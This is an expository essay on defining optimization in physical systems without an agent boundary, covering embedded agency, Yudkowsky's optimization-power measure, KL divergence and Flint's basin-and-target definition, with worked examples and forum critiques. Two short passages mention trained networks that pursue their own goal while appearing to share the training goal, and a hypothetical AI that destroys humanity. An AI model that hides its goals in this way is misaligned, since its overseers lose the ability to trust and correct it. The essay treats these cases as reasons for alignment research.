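# Defining optimization in physical systems without an agent boundary

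## Why define optimization without an agent?

In computer science and engineering, optimization means finding the option that scores best on some measure, such as the shortest route between two cities. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, use the word more broadly for any process that pushes part of the world into a narrow range of states it would otherwise be unlikely to reach. Builders do this when they turn timber into a house, and natural selection does it without a plan. Most theories of optimization start with an agent, which perceives and acts, and treat everything else as its environment. Since 2020, a few alignment researchers, publishing mainly on online forums, have tried to define optimization without this division, or at least to rely on it much less.

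### The line between agent and environment

In the usual picture, an agent and its environment interact in a loop. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment sends back an observation, often with a number called a reward. Nothing else passes between them. The agent chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. Alignment researchers call the dividing line between the two the agent boundary, or the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who took mind and matter to be separate substances.

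This picture makes choosing easy to define. If f(a) is the reward that follows when the agent takes action a, the best action is whichever a makes f(a) largest, written arg max f(a).

Modellers have considerable freedom in where they draw the boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from their textbook on reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), usually puts it inside the body. A robot's motors and sensors count as environment, and so do a person's muscles and skeleton, because whatever the agent cannot change at will lies outside it. Actions can be as small as setting the voltage on a motor or as large as the chapter's example of deciding whether to have lunch. This freedom is harmless when training a program to play a game, but it suggests that the boundary belongs to the description of a robot more than to the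 robot itself.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, is a pure example of the loop between agent and environment. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis. An environment described by an ℓ-bit program gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI discards the hypotheses that its observations contradict, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those that remain. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. Events in the environment can change what AIXI observes but not the policy by which it chooses actions.

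### Agents made of the same matter as the world

Unlike the game player, a robot or a person can be directly changed by its environment. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the examples of a psychedelic mushroom that alters how the eater thinks and an agent that drops an anvil on its own head. Neither fits the loop, because the mushroom and the anvil affect the agent's thinking directly instead of sending it an observation. If the boundary were real, nothing in the world could kill the agent or tamper with its reasoning.

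Demski and Garrabrant showed how much of the theory of rational choice depends on the boundary between agent and environment in *Embedded Agents* (2018), and they extended the argument in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which works as a function from button presses to pixels. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change.

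Emmy is part of the environment she reasons about, so her choice of action is one more fact about that environment. She has no separate function f into which she can feed different actions to compare the results. Suppose she can pick up either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will pick up the five. The usual rule for finding the expected value of taking the ten divides by the probability that she takes it. That probability is zero, so the calculation gives 0/0, and the rule cannot tell her that ten dollars is better than five.

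Emmy's boundary is also unclear. The world is larger than she is, so it may contain copies of her. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, they will make the same decisions, and whether Emmy controls one body or two depends on where we draw her boundary. She is also too small to store even one complete hypothesis about the world that contains her, while AIXI holds all of them.

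One response is to repair the agent model, most directly by having AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter studied this repair in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the repaired model's probability for the correct observations falls towards zero, while the original model's stays above a fixed positive value. This is a worst-case result, because an adversary picks the actions and the agent might never produce such a sequence on its own. A normalized version of the repaired model does learn deterministic environments. Another variant, built on hypothetical devices called reflective oracles, avoids the difficulty but still assumes unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related gap in the original model. An environment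 that contains a second AIXI is outside the set of environments AIXI considers, so the usual guarantees don't apply.

### Yudkowsky's measure

The repairs above start from an agent and try to fit it into the world. Another line of work starts from outcomes, and its main early product is a measure by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky 2008) uses the example of a Toyota Corolla. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms make a car of any kind, and fewer still make one that a driver would like at least as much. The smaller the fraction of arrangements at least as good as the Corolla, the more strongly the process that produced it optimized.

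Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns this into a recipe. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best, count those that rank at least as high as the outcome x that actually happened, and compare that count with the total:

OP(x) = log₂ ( number of possible outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as x )

The logarithm measures optimization in bits, and each extra bit halves the size of the target. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result shows log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization. Twenty bits correspond to hitting a target with a probability of about one in a million.

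When outcomes are not equally likely, or are too many to count, probability takes the place of counting:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the reference distribution, the probabilities that would hold without optimization. People disagree about which distribution to use. An action with an uncertain result gets the average score of its possible outcomes.

The phrase "at least as good" makes the definition depend on an agent, because an outcome is good only by somebody's ranking. Yudkowsky's calculation requires the preference ordering of "the agent or optimization process". For example, if thirty coin flips produce a jumbled string of heads and tails, and a mind wanted exactly that string, the result is the best of 2³⁰ possible outcomes and scores 30 bits, but if nobody wanted anything, there is no ranking from which to calculate a score.

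Yudkowsky proposed that an observer should ascribe preferences to a system only if doing so shortens the total description of its behavior, including the description of the preferences. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is already as short as "it wants to land heads". Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, passes because an onlooker can predict that it will win without predicting any of its moves.

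The test has two problems. First, some natural processes have no consistent ranking. In evolution, gene variant A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A, and Yudkowsky accepts that such a cycle does not count as optimization. Second, the answer varies with the observer. Yudkowsky grants that a mind powerful enough to follow every moving part of a human brain might not need to describe the human in terms of goals, so the same person could pass the test for one observer and fail it for another. Anyone who wants optimization to be a physical fact about a system will find that unsatisfactory. Daniel Filan also objects that definitions of this sort can class a bottle cap or a human liver as an optimizer. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a later essay, keeps a ranking of states but does not base it on preferences, so a ball rolling down a hill counts as optimizing even though it gets no satisfaction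 from the descent.

### States, basins and bits

To describe the ball without referring to preferences, researchers use dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. For example, the state of a pendulum swinging in one plane is fixed by its angle and velocity, and the set of all possible pairs of angle and velocity is its configuration space. (Physicists usually call this phase space and keep "configuration space" for positions alone, but the literature on optimizing systems uses the term for the whole state.) As the pendulum swings, its state traces a path through that space, called a trajectory.

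With friction, a pendulum ends up hanging straight down at rest from nearly every starting point. That state is an attractor. An attractor is a set of one or more states that a system tends towards from many starting points and stays near after a slight disturbance. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin of attraction. A pendulum balanced upright is also at rest, but the slightest touch makes it fall, so the upright state is not an attractor. An ideal pendulum without friction has no attractor, because it swings for ever and a push changes its swing permanently.

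Most basins have edges. A ball that starts inside a valley rolls to the bottom, and one that starts beyond the ridge ends up somewhere else. The edges can also be intricate. Newton's method starts from a guess at the solution of an equation and improves it step by step. For x³ − 2x² − 11x + 12 = 0, a first guess of 2.35287527 leads to the solution 4, and a first guess of 2.35284172 leads to the solution −3. Each solution is an attractor, and the two guesses lie in different basins even though they differ by only about 0.00003.

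Basins describe where a system goes, but measuring how far it has narrowed the possibilities requires a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible state. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, illustrates this with a marble in a box that has 16 slots. At first, each slot has probability 1/16. After someone tips the box onto its side, shakes it and sets it down, the marble is in one of the 4 slots on the lower side, each with probability 1/4. The number of possible slots has halved twice, a reduction of 2 bits.

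The general formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution P from a reference distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ ( P(x) ÷ Q(x) )

The sum runs over all states x. For the marble, P is the distribution after the shaking and Q the one before. Each of the 4 lower slots contributes 1/4 × log₂(4), or half a bit, and the 12 empty slots contribute nothing, so the total is 2 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. It also reflects unevenness that a count of slots would miss. If the marble ended up in the 4 lower slots with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the divergence would be 2.25 bits. The order of P and Q matters. Swapping them in the marble example makes the divergence infinite, because some slots that were possible before the shaking have zero probability after it.

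This calculation uses no ranking of the slots. If the box's owner wants the marble in the lower slots and likes them all equally, Yudkowsky's formula also gives 2 bits. If the owner wants it anywhere else, all 16 slots are at least as good as the one it landed in, and Yudkowsky's formula gives zero. The KL divergence is 2 bits either way. Because it needs no ranking, it is easier to apply to a system with no evident wishes, but it does not measure whether the outcome served anyone's aims.

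### Why alignment researchers want such a definition

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that steer the world strongly towards outcomes people do not want. In Yudkowsky's account, the strength of the steering is what matters. An AI that breaks into computer networks and wipes out humanity is just as deadly even if critics insist that it is mechanical and not really intelligent.

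Some of these systems may not have been designed as agents. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search through a rich enough space of possibilities can find something that runs its own search, in pursuit of its own goal, and has an incentive to appear to share the goal of the original search. Training a neural network is a search through an enormous space of possible networks, so the designer's intentions do not determine what the trained network contains.

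In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Alex Altair writes that a formal definition of optimization should help determine whether a given machine-learning system is or contains an optimizer, whether a single snapshot of a system can show that optimization will occur, and whether a powerful optimizer could stay confined to one domain. Altair's test cases include a ball on a hill, a gas at equilibrium, biological evolution and the entire universe, few of which have an obvious agent. Altair also suspects that any process able to optimize successfully in many different worlds must be something like an agent, with a model of the world it is in. Defining optimization in terms of agents would assume this claim, which Altair wants to prove.

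Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization without an agent boundary. It calls a whole physical system optimizing if the system tends to move from a broad basin of starting states to a small set of target states, even when disturbed on the way. Wentworth's 2022 proposal keeps a boundary but makes its exact position unimportant, by counting only the influence that survives many intermediate steps between an optimizer and the distant things it affects.

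## What does Flint's definition say, and how does it sort particular systems?

Flint's definition applies to a whole system, which includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. In *The ground of optimization*, he calls a system an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a set of target configurations (the target set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and keeps moving towards the same targets despite perturbations along the way. A perturbation is any change to the system's state while it is running, such as a shove, a missing part or an altered number in a computer's memory.

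The target set has to be smaller than the basin, because otherwise the system would only be staying where it already was. The target set can still have many members. If someone cuts a few branches off a young tree, it will grow into a different shape but still reach its full size, and Flint counts every full-grown shape as a target. He requires a system to recover from only some kinds of perturbation.

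Flint requires the system to be described physically. For a computer searching for the lowest point of a mathematical function, he defines the configuration space as the set of possible arrangements of the computer's atoms, not the set of numbers the program might try. The basin contains the arrangements in which a working computer is running the program, and the target set contains those in which its memory holds the right answer. A description that included only the numbers would treat the computer as an outside force acting on them, which would reintroduce the agent boundary.

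Flint says that an optimizing system "dies" when a perturbation pushes it out of its basin, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth being pushed out of its basin. He also thinks people discover optimizing systems more than they design them. On this view, the world already contains countless basins, and people use one by putting things into it and letting them evolve.

### A program for the square root of two

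Flint's first example is a short Python program that calculates √2. It looks for the value of x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible, which happens when x² = 2. The program starts with a guess, works out the slope of the function there, moves the guess a little way downhill, and repeats. Programmers call this gradient descent. The slope at x is 4x(x² − 2), and Flint uses a step size of 0.001, so each pass through the loop replaces x with

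x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

If the first guess is 1, the slope is −4, so the second guess is 1.004 and the third is about 1.008. Near √2, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error, so each further correct decimal digit takes about 143 steps. The loop stops when the slope's magnitude is less than 10⁻⁸. That takes roughly 1,300 steps and leaves the guess within a billionth of √2.

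Suppose the guess has reached 1.4 and someone uses a debugger to change it to 10 while the program is running. The next three guesses are 6.08, 5.23 and 4.70, and they keep falling until they reach √2. The loop keeps no record of its earlier guesses, so the new value acts as a new starting point. Most software does not behave like this. Flint compares the loop to a web server, which will probably crash or send back a wrong answer if someone overwrites a variable it is using to answer a request.

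Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, and he takes the starting set to be every number the computer can represent. That set is too large, as a few other first guesses show.

| First guess | Second guess | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | Settles at √2 |
| −1 | −1.004 | Settles at −√2 |
| 0 | none | Stops immediately at 0 |
| 16 | −0.256 | Settles at −√2 |
| 22 | −20.416 | Settles at √2 |
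| 23 | −25.484 | Grows without limit |

The function has two lowest points, at √2 and −√2, with a hump between them that peaks at 0. The slope is zero at the peak, so the program stops there with the wrong answer. Large guesses fail because the slope is too steep. A step from above about 15.9 overshoots zero and lands on the negative side, and from there the program can end up at either root. At √502, or about 22.4, each step only flips the sign of the guess, and beyond that point every step also increases its size. Starting from 23, the guess has 95 digits after seven steps, and on the next pass the program crashes because the numbers are too large for Python.

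A smaller step size moves this edge outwards but never removes it. For a step size s, the edge is at √(2 + 1/(2s)), so making the step ten times smaller moves it only to about 70.7.

The size of the basin therefore depends on the target set. If the only target is √2, the basin runs from just above 0 to about 15.9, with some further patches on both sides of zero. If −√2 is also a target, the basin includes almost everything between −22.4 and 22.4. The correction is consistent with Flint's definition, since he expects basins to have edges, but it means that the system still reaches a target after x is overwritten only if the new value is in the basin.

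### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint suggests three ways to compare optimizing systems. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still find its way across the city if someone moves it to a different place on the road, but probably not if someone scrambles the part of its memory that holds critical code. The square-root program can absorb changes to x and some changes to the step size. Nearby guesses still move towards √2 at any step size below 0.125, but move away from it at larger ones.

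Duality is the degree to which a system can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Flint's example of high duality is a robot moving a vase, where the robot is the optimizing part. The robot can cope with many changes to the vase or the room, but a small change to the robot can easily leave it useless. A tree has very low duality because no separate part of it makes the rest grow.

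Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give a system a new target set while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few of the robot's memory registers is enough to make it take the vase somewhere else. Generally, no microscopic change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different place. A tree is in between, because someone would have to alter the DNA in all of its cells at once to make it grow leaves of another shape.

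By this standard, the square-root program is highly retargetable. If a programmer changes the 2 to a 3 in the line that calculates the slope, the program finds √3, about 1.732, instead. The outer edge of the basin hardly moves, from √502 to √503. In an ordinary text file the characters 2 and 3 differ by a single bit, so this is about as small as a change to a program can be. (A 2 also appears in the line that calculates the function's value, but changing that one has no effect on the answer, because the program never uses the value.)

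Some small changes give a system a new target but also make it less robust. If the programmer replaces the minus sign in the update with a plus sign, the program climbs the hump and settles at 0, but only from guesses between −√2 and √2. Guesses farther from 0 diverge. The program is still an optimizing system, but it is much less robust than the original, so Flint would not count this as retargeting in the full sense.

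### Builders, balls and trees

To show that the definition applies to people as well as programs, Flint imagines a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, beds, lighting, a power source, building materials, a blueprint, and suitable instructions and incentives. Left alone, this system tends toward a state that includes a finished house. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. The basin covers the many arrangements that include healthy builders and usable materials, but not every arrangement of the same atoms, since most of those contain no builders.

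The builders presumably want to finish the house, but Flint's definition does not depend on it. Their plans and wishes are part of the chamber's physical state, and whether the chamber counts as an optimizing system depends only on how it behaves when disturbed.

A ball in a valley also meets Flint's definition. Its basin is the whole valley and its target is the bottom. If someone moves or pushes the ball, it still ends up there. But it withstands few other kinds of change. For example, it stops rolling if someone reshapes it into a cube, so Flint treats it as a weak case of optimization.

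He then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The basin and the target set stay the same, but a barrier across the slope no longer stops the ball, because a capable robot will lift it over. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees, with a continuous range of systems between the ball alone and the ball with a clever robot.

The robot also adds weaknesses. Hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling downhill, but flipping one bit in the wrong place can disable a robot. The larger system therefore withstands more big perturbations but fewer tiny ones. Flint gives no rule for combining the two kinds of robustness into a single score, so calling a system "more robust" depends on a judgment about which perturbations matter.

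A tiny change could also flip a sign in the robot's code, so that it carries the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. The new system can be about as robust as the old one. Flint thinks this sort of change may point towards something like the idea of an agent. Someone who could find the right tiny changes could choose which target the whole system moves towards.

Flint's fullest example is a tree in a sealed 100-metre cube with fertile soil and suitable air. Almost every possible arrangement of the atoms in the cube is gas. The basin is the set of rare arrangements that contain a living tree or a viable seed, and the target set contains the much rarer ones in which the tree has grown as large as it can. The tree will keep growing towards its full size if someone moves the soil, strips off leaves or saws off a branch. Flint says it will even sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it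 down at the base. In 2020 he knew of no machine that could recover from anything comparable.

Flint considers natural selection and DNA as candidates for what does the optimizing in the tree. Natural selection produced the seed, but it is not in the sealed space and does not drive the growth of this tree. DNA is a better candidate, because it stays the same throughout the tree's life and small changes to it can be harmful. But each cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference. DNA also does nothing without the cell's machinery and the water and energy that the rest of the tree supplies. Flint concludes that the tree does not divide into an optimizing part and an optimized part.

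Someone might still object that a tree has no intention of growing tall. Flint sets the question of intention aside, but he suspects the objection comes from people assuming that other systems must resemble their picture of themselves, with one central mind in charge. He doubts that this picture is accurate even for people.

### Billiard balls, satellites and the universe

Flint does not count a billiard table with moving balls as an optimizing system. If someone moves one ball, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, and he finds no kind of perturbation that the system can recover from. This conclusion depends on treating particular arrangements of balls as the targets. But the balls always come to rest eventually, wherever anyone moves them, and critics have asked who decides which description of the target counts.

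Flint also concludes that a satellite orbiting the Earth is not an optimizing system, although its motion is far more predictable than that of billiard balls. A satellite in a circular orbit 7,000 km from the Earth's centre moves at about 7.5 km a second. If a brief push speeds it up by 10 metres a second, the far side of its orbit rises by about 37 km. Without air resistance, the satellite stays in the new orbit indefinitely instead of returning to the old one.

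Later in *The ground of optimization*, however, he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which he explains as a loop of states that a system settles into, all of them in the target set. That would make the satellite an optimizing system, which conflicts with the earlier passage.

The first verdict is right. In mathematics, a limit cycle is a closed path that at least one other path spirals towards, as time runs either forwards or backwards. To serve as a target set, a limit cycle must attract the paths around it as time runs forwards. The paths next to an ideal satellite's orbit are also closed orbits, and none of them spirals into its neighbour, so the satellite, like the frictionless pendulum, has no attractor.

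A pendulum clock does have a limit cycle. Its mechanism gives the pendulum a small push on each swing, which replaces the energy lost to friction. If the pendulum swings too widely, friction removes more energy than the mechanism supplies, and the swing shrinks back to its usual width. A swing that is too narrow grows back to that width, unless it is so small that the mechanism stops working. A satellite would also pass the test if it had thrusters and a control system that returned it to a chosen orbit.

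The universe as a whole is a harder case because, by the second law of thermodynamics, it moves towards maximum entropy, a state in which matter and energy are spread out almost evenly. But Flint argues that nearly all possible arrangements of matter already look like that, so the target set would take up almost the entire basin. Only unusual arrangements, such as those with stars and galaxies, lie outside it. He concludes that the universe is either not an optimizing system or an extremely weak one.

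The same thing happens on a small scale with a tray of 1,000 coins. If all of them start heads up and someone shakes the tray hard, the number of heads will almost certainly end up between 450 and 550. But about 99.9% of all possible arrangements are in that range, so relative to the full set, the shaking has narrowed the possibilities by only about 0.002 bits.

Entropy is a problem for the other examples too. If Flint's sealed chamber stays shut for long enough, the builders run out of power and food, the house decays, and the chamber fills with gas. Strictly speaking, no closed system stays at its target forever. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only whether the system tends towards its target up to some time T. He does not think the problem is serious, since engineers say that a thermostat keeps a house warm without adding that both will one day fall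 apart.

### Robustness instead of improbability

Under Flint's definition, whether a system is optimizing depends on whether it would still reach its targets if someone interfered while it was in motion. Yudkowsky's measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* can give quite different answers because it scores a finished outcome by how unlikely it was that anything at least as good would turn up by chance.

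The Toyota Corolla scores very high on Yudkowsky's measure, but a parked car does not repair its own dents, so it is not an optimizing system by Flint's definition. The factory, together with its workers and stock of parts, probably is. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is the opposite case. It is robust to pushes, but if the reference distribution already includes gravity, the ball's arrival at the bottom is expected and it scores close to zero on Yudkowsky's measure.

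Flint's definition needs no ranking of outcomes or reference distribution, but it requires knowing how a system would respond to disturbances that may never happen. Someone can look at a single finished car and try to estimate how improbable it is, but judging a factory by Flint's definition requires removing a few of its parts and watching what happens, or having a model of the factory good enough to predict the result.

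### The bottle cap and the liver

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan shared Demski and Garrabrant's worry that training might produce a neural network that runs its own search for its own goal. Nobody would notice as long as that goal closely followed the reward used in training. Filan wanted a definition that would let programmers tell from examining an algorithm whether it was optimizing, ideally without running it.

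Many definitions cannot do this because they depend only on a system's effects. Under these definitions, a system optimizes some quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. Filan puts definitions by Yudkowsky and the researcher Caspar Oesterheld in this group.

The first counterexample is a lid on a bottle of water, which Filan credits to Abram Demski. The lid keeps in water that would otherwise probably evaporate or spill, so a definition based on effects counts the lid as an optimizer of water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong because the lid is only a rigid object, designed by an optimizer that wanted the water to stay put.

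Filan admits that the example is not very strong against Yudkowsky. A lid fails Yudkowsky's description-length test because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is shorter than any account of its goals. But Filan is uneasy about relying on this test. A program might pursue a goal badly, in complicated ways that anyone with the source code could predict, and Filan would still want to call it an optimizer.

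Filan's second counterexample is the human liver, which has no such short description. If Filan's liver disappeared, Filan would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of the body works, it is also hard to think of anything the liver could do to make Filan's bank balance much higher. By the test of effects, the liver is optimizing the bank balance. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver removes toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion. It is linked to income because evolution shaped livers to keep bodies working, and people need working bodies to earn money.

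Flint does not count a capped bottle of water as an optimizing system because the target set is no smaller than the basin. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does nothing to return a molecule placed outside. Flint compares this to a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay bound together without the rock moving towards any smaller set of states. This objection would not apply to a bottle that drew in stray water from the surrounding air.

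For the liver, Flint considers a much larger system that includes the person who wants to make money and the whole economy around them. The basin contains the states in which the person is healthy and has that goal, and the targets are the states with a high bank balance. Flint accepts that this system is optimizing because a person can overcome many obstacles to earning money. He notes that a bank balance has no maximum, so the system can keep moving toward higher balances without ever reaching a final state. This doesn't fit well with a definition based on a target set.

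He then declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer. The system needs the liver and many other parts, and Flint sees no reason to expect that any single part does the optimizing. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is the true source of its motion. He proposes dissolving the concept of an optimizer and asking only whether the whole system is an optimizing system. He grants that the concept is still useful for designing intelligent systems, but he warns against treating it as a basic feature of the world.

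This deals with the liver, but only by abandoning Filan's question. Filan wanted to learn about one part, the trained network, from its inner workings, and in a later review of the post knew of no definition that allowed this. Flint's doesn't either, because the same network could belong to an optimizing system in one setting and not in another, and telling which requires studying how the whole system responds to disturbances.

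## Does the definition admit too much or leave out too much?

Flint refused to say whether the liver is an optimizer, so his definition has to be judged by how it classifies whole systems. In the comments under his essay, some readers named systems that meet the definition but that nobody would want to call optimizers, and others named clear cases of optimization that do not meet it. Flint replied to many of these readers and conceded several points.

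### Metal bars and black holes

If one half of an insulated metal bar is at 100 °C and the other is at 20 °C, heat flows between them until the whole bar is at 60 °C. If someone meanwhile holds a match to one spot, the bar still ends up at an even temperature, though a slightly higher one. Described by its temperatures, the bar has a small target set (the even distributions) and a huge basin (every distribution that leaves the bar solid), so it is an optimizing system under the definition.

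Heat conduction in a bar also withstands damage better than an AI does, since the rest of the bar keeps conducting heat after someone cuts a piece off, while losing one small piece of its computer can disable an AI completely. The critic who raised the example liked Flint's definition but wanted a further test of how interesting a case of optimization is. Such a test would help researchers looking for optimization in a neural network during training. They might find that the average size of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, always returns to the same range. Flint's definition offers no way to distinguish that harmless regularity from a dangerous goal.

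Ranking these systems by robustness requires measuring the size of perturbations, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that anyone could do this without reintroducing the agent. Flicking a switch is a tiny physical change, but it can turn off a powerful AI. To explain why it should count as a large perturbation, an observer must already know that the computer is doing the optimizing. Ngo preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs, such as planning towards a goal, and admitted that this first attempt would exclude evolution.

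Ngo also passed on an example from Ramana Kumar, another alignment researcher. If someone adds a large black hole to the middle of a galaxy and it swallows more and more of the galaxy, the galaxy seems to be optimizing for a bigger black hole. Flint agreed that this is an optimizing system, and said the same of a large planet among smaller ones if they eventually collapse into it. He compared both to the ball rolling downhill, since neither responds meaningfully to obstacles, and concluded that his definition is not yet a good account of agency.

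Flint's answer depends on the stars falling into the black hole. But a star can orbit a black hole as a satellite orbits the Earth, and after a nudge it follows a new orbit. The galaxy qualifies only if something, such as friction with gas, reduces the stars' orbital energy.

### Redrawing the sets

Flint excluded the capped bottle of water because its target set is as large as its basin. One critic replied that this result depends on Flint's choice of basin. Suppose the bottle stands in a sealed room, and its cap lets water molecules in but never out. Sooner or later every stray molecule hits the cap, passes through and stays inside. This bottle fails the definition if the basin contains only arrangements with all the water in the bottle, as in Flint's analysis, but meets it if the basin contains arrangements with water anywhere in the room.

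There is a good answer to this. In dynamical systems theory nobody is free to choose the basin, because the target set and the system's behavior determine it. For the one-way cap the basin includes water all over the room, and for an ordinary cap it does not. Flint accepted a similar case, a container that evaporates water poured anywhere inside it and condenses it in the centre, as an optimizing system with nothing resembling agency. (A one-way cap would need a source of power. Without one, it would lower the entropy of the water at no cost, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.)

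The choice of target set is harder to settle. Air resistance slowly brings down a real satellite in low orbit. If the target is wreckage on the ground, the satellite is an optimizing system much like a ball in a valley, drag is part of that system, and any thrusters that hold the satellite up are a perturbation. If the target is the orbit, the thrusters are part of the system and drag is the perturbation.

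Flint concludes that a billiard table does not recover from any kind of change. This is true of the balls' positions but false of their velocities. Ignoring spin, 16 balls on a table have 32 position coordinates and 32 velocity coordinates, and friction brings all 32 velocities to zero no matter where someone moves the balls. If "all balls at rest" is an acceptable target, the table is an optimizing system.

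Most people would find "all balls at rest" a dull target and "a finished house" a real one. A commenter argued that such judgments mostly determine what counts as a target in practice, because an observer counts a set of states as a target when it seems to form a natural class. Observers learn from experience which classes seem natural. People also build systems around the classes they already recognize, and other observers learn to recognize the same classes from those systems.

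### How the configuration space changes the score

Even when everyone agrees on the target, the amount of narrowing depends on which variables the configuration space includes. Suppose a rule repeatedly halves a whole number from 0 to 7, rounding down each time. Starting from 7, it gives 3, then 1, then 0, and every other starting number also ends at 0. The rule narrows eight possible states to one, a reduction of log₂(8/1) = 3 bits.

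The machine could also have a register, a small piece of memory that can hold any of 16 values and plays no part in the halving. If the machine doesn't change the register, there are 8 × 16 = 128 starting states and 16 final ones, and the score is still 3 bits. If the machine resets the register to zero at every step, all 128 starting states lead to a single final state, and the score rises to 7 bits.

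| Configuration space | Starting states | Final states | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 8 | 1 | 3 bits |
| Number and a register left alone | 128 | 16 | 3 bits |
| Number and a 16-value register, reset to zero | 128 | 1 | 7 bits |
| Number and a 32-bit register, reset to zero | 2³⁵ | 1 | 35 bits |

The extra register can be any size, so the commenter who raised this objection concluded that any system could be made to look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. A program that only sets one variable to zero has the same problem. Its score grows with the size of the variable, although the task gets no harder in any ordinary sense.

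Flint requires a physical description, which prevents part of this problem because nobody can add an imaginary register to a configuration space made of arrangements of real atoms. But adding real registers also raises the score, and so does extending the system's boundary to include a second machine that happens to be nearby. The 7 bits are a correct total for the two processes together, but that total is a poor measure of how good the machine is at halving.

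The commenter suggested requiring the simplest adequate configuration space. Observers might still disagree about what is simplest, so the commenter hoped for a guarantee like the one for Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string. The commenter was unsure whether anything similar holds for optimizing systems. Another suggestion was to consider how many other systems share the same target set, so that reaching a target almost any system reaches would count for little.

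### Optimizing in a single step

Wentworth's main objection to Flint's definition was that it requires time. Some programs find the best answer without moving towards it. To minimize x² − 6x + 10, for example, a program can work out the slope, 2x − 6, set it equal to zero and solve for x = 3. It never has a current guess that moves downhill, so nobody can overwrite that guess mid-run. The mathematical problem of minimizing a function does not involve time either, and Wentworth thought it would be very surprising if a definition of optimization had to.

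Flint called the case fascinating but asked why the dependence on time was an objection. The discussion then turned to methods that look direct but contain repeated steps. The quadratic formula, for instance, needs a square root, which a computer may calculate by successive approximation. Wentworth pointed out that this inner loop optimizes something other than the original function. An AI could work similarly, splitting a hard problem into small ones, solving each by repeated improvement and combining the answers in a single step. Ensuring that each small loop had the right objective would then not be enough to ensure that the whole AI did.

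Another reply was to take the state of the whole computer as the configuration, so that the run is a path from "problem loaded, no answer yet" to "answer in memory". Critics noted that the starting states might not include any target states, whereas Flint's definition requires the target set to lie inside the basin. Adding the states of finished runs to the basin easily meets this requirement.

Robustness is the bigger obstacle. Suppose that after the program finishes, someone changes its stored answer from 3 to 10. The 10 stays. If the same algebra runs in an endless loop, the next pass restores the 3. Only the looping version is an optimizing system under Flint's definition, although both versions solve the same problem by the same method. Flint's own program for √2 has this limitation too, because it stops correcting its guess when its loop ends. His definition therefore depends on whether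 a system keeps correcting itself, which is a different property from finding the best answer.

### Goals without a destination

Ngo described a traveller whose goal is to go as fast as possible. Nothing with mass can reach the speed of light, and for every speed below it there is a faster one, so the set of fastest states is empty. Flint had noticed the same problem with bank balances. His definition requires a set of target states, so it doesn't fit goals like these, where a better state always exists.

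Ngo also thought that Flint had never defined moving "towards" the target set. If a system must reach the set to count, the definition excludes systems that get steadily closer without arriving. If getting closer is enough, the definition needs a measure of closeness, but such a measure already ranks every state, so separating targets from non-targets adds little. Ngo proposed replacing the target set with a utility function, which gives every state a score, and calling a system optimizing if its score tends to rise despite perturbations.

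The two approaches are closer than they seem, because a utility function amounts to a series of nested target sets: the states that score at least 1, those that score at least 2, and so on. The traveller enters these sets one after another, and there is always a smaller one left to enter.

Flint worried that the definition would admit everything, because whatever a system does, someone can invent a ranking of states that it moves up. He considered accepting only rankings with a short description, or a shorter one than rival explanations have, but found that "quite dicey". Above all, he wanted to keep the idea that an optimizing system gets back on track after a disturbance.

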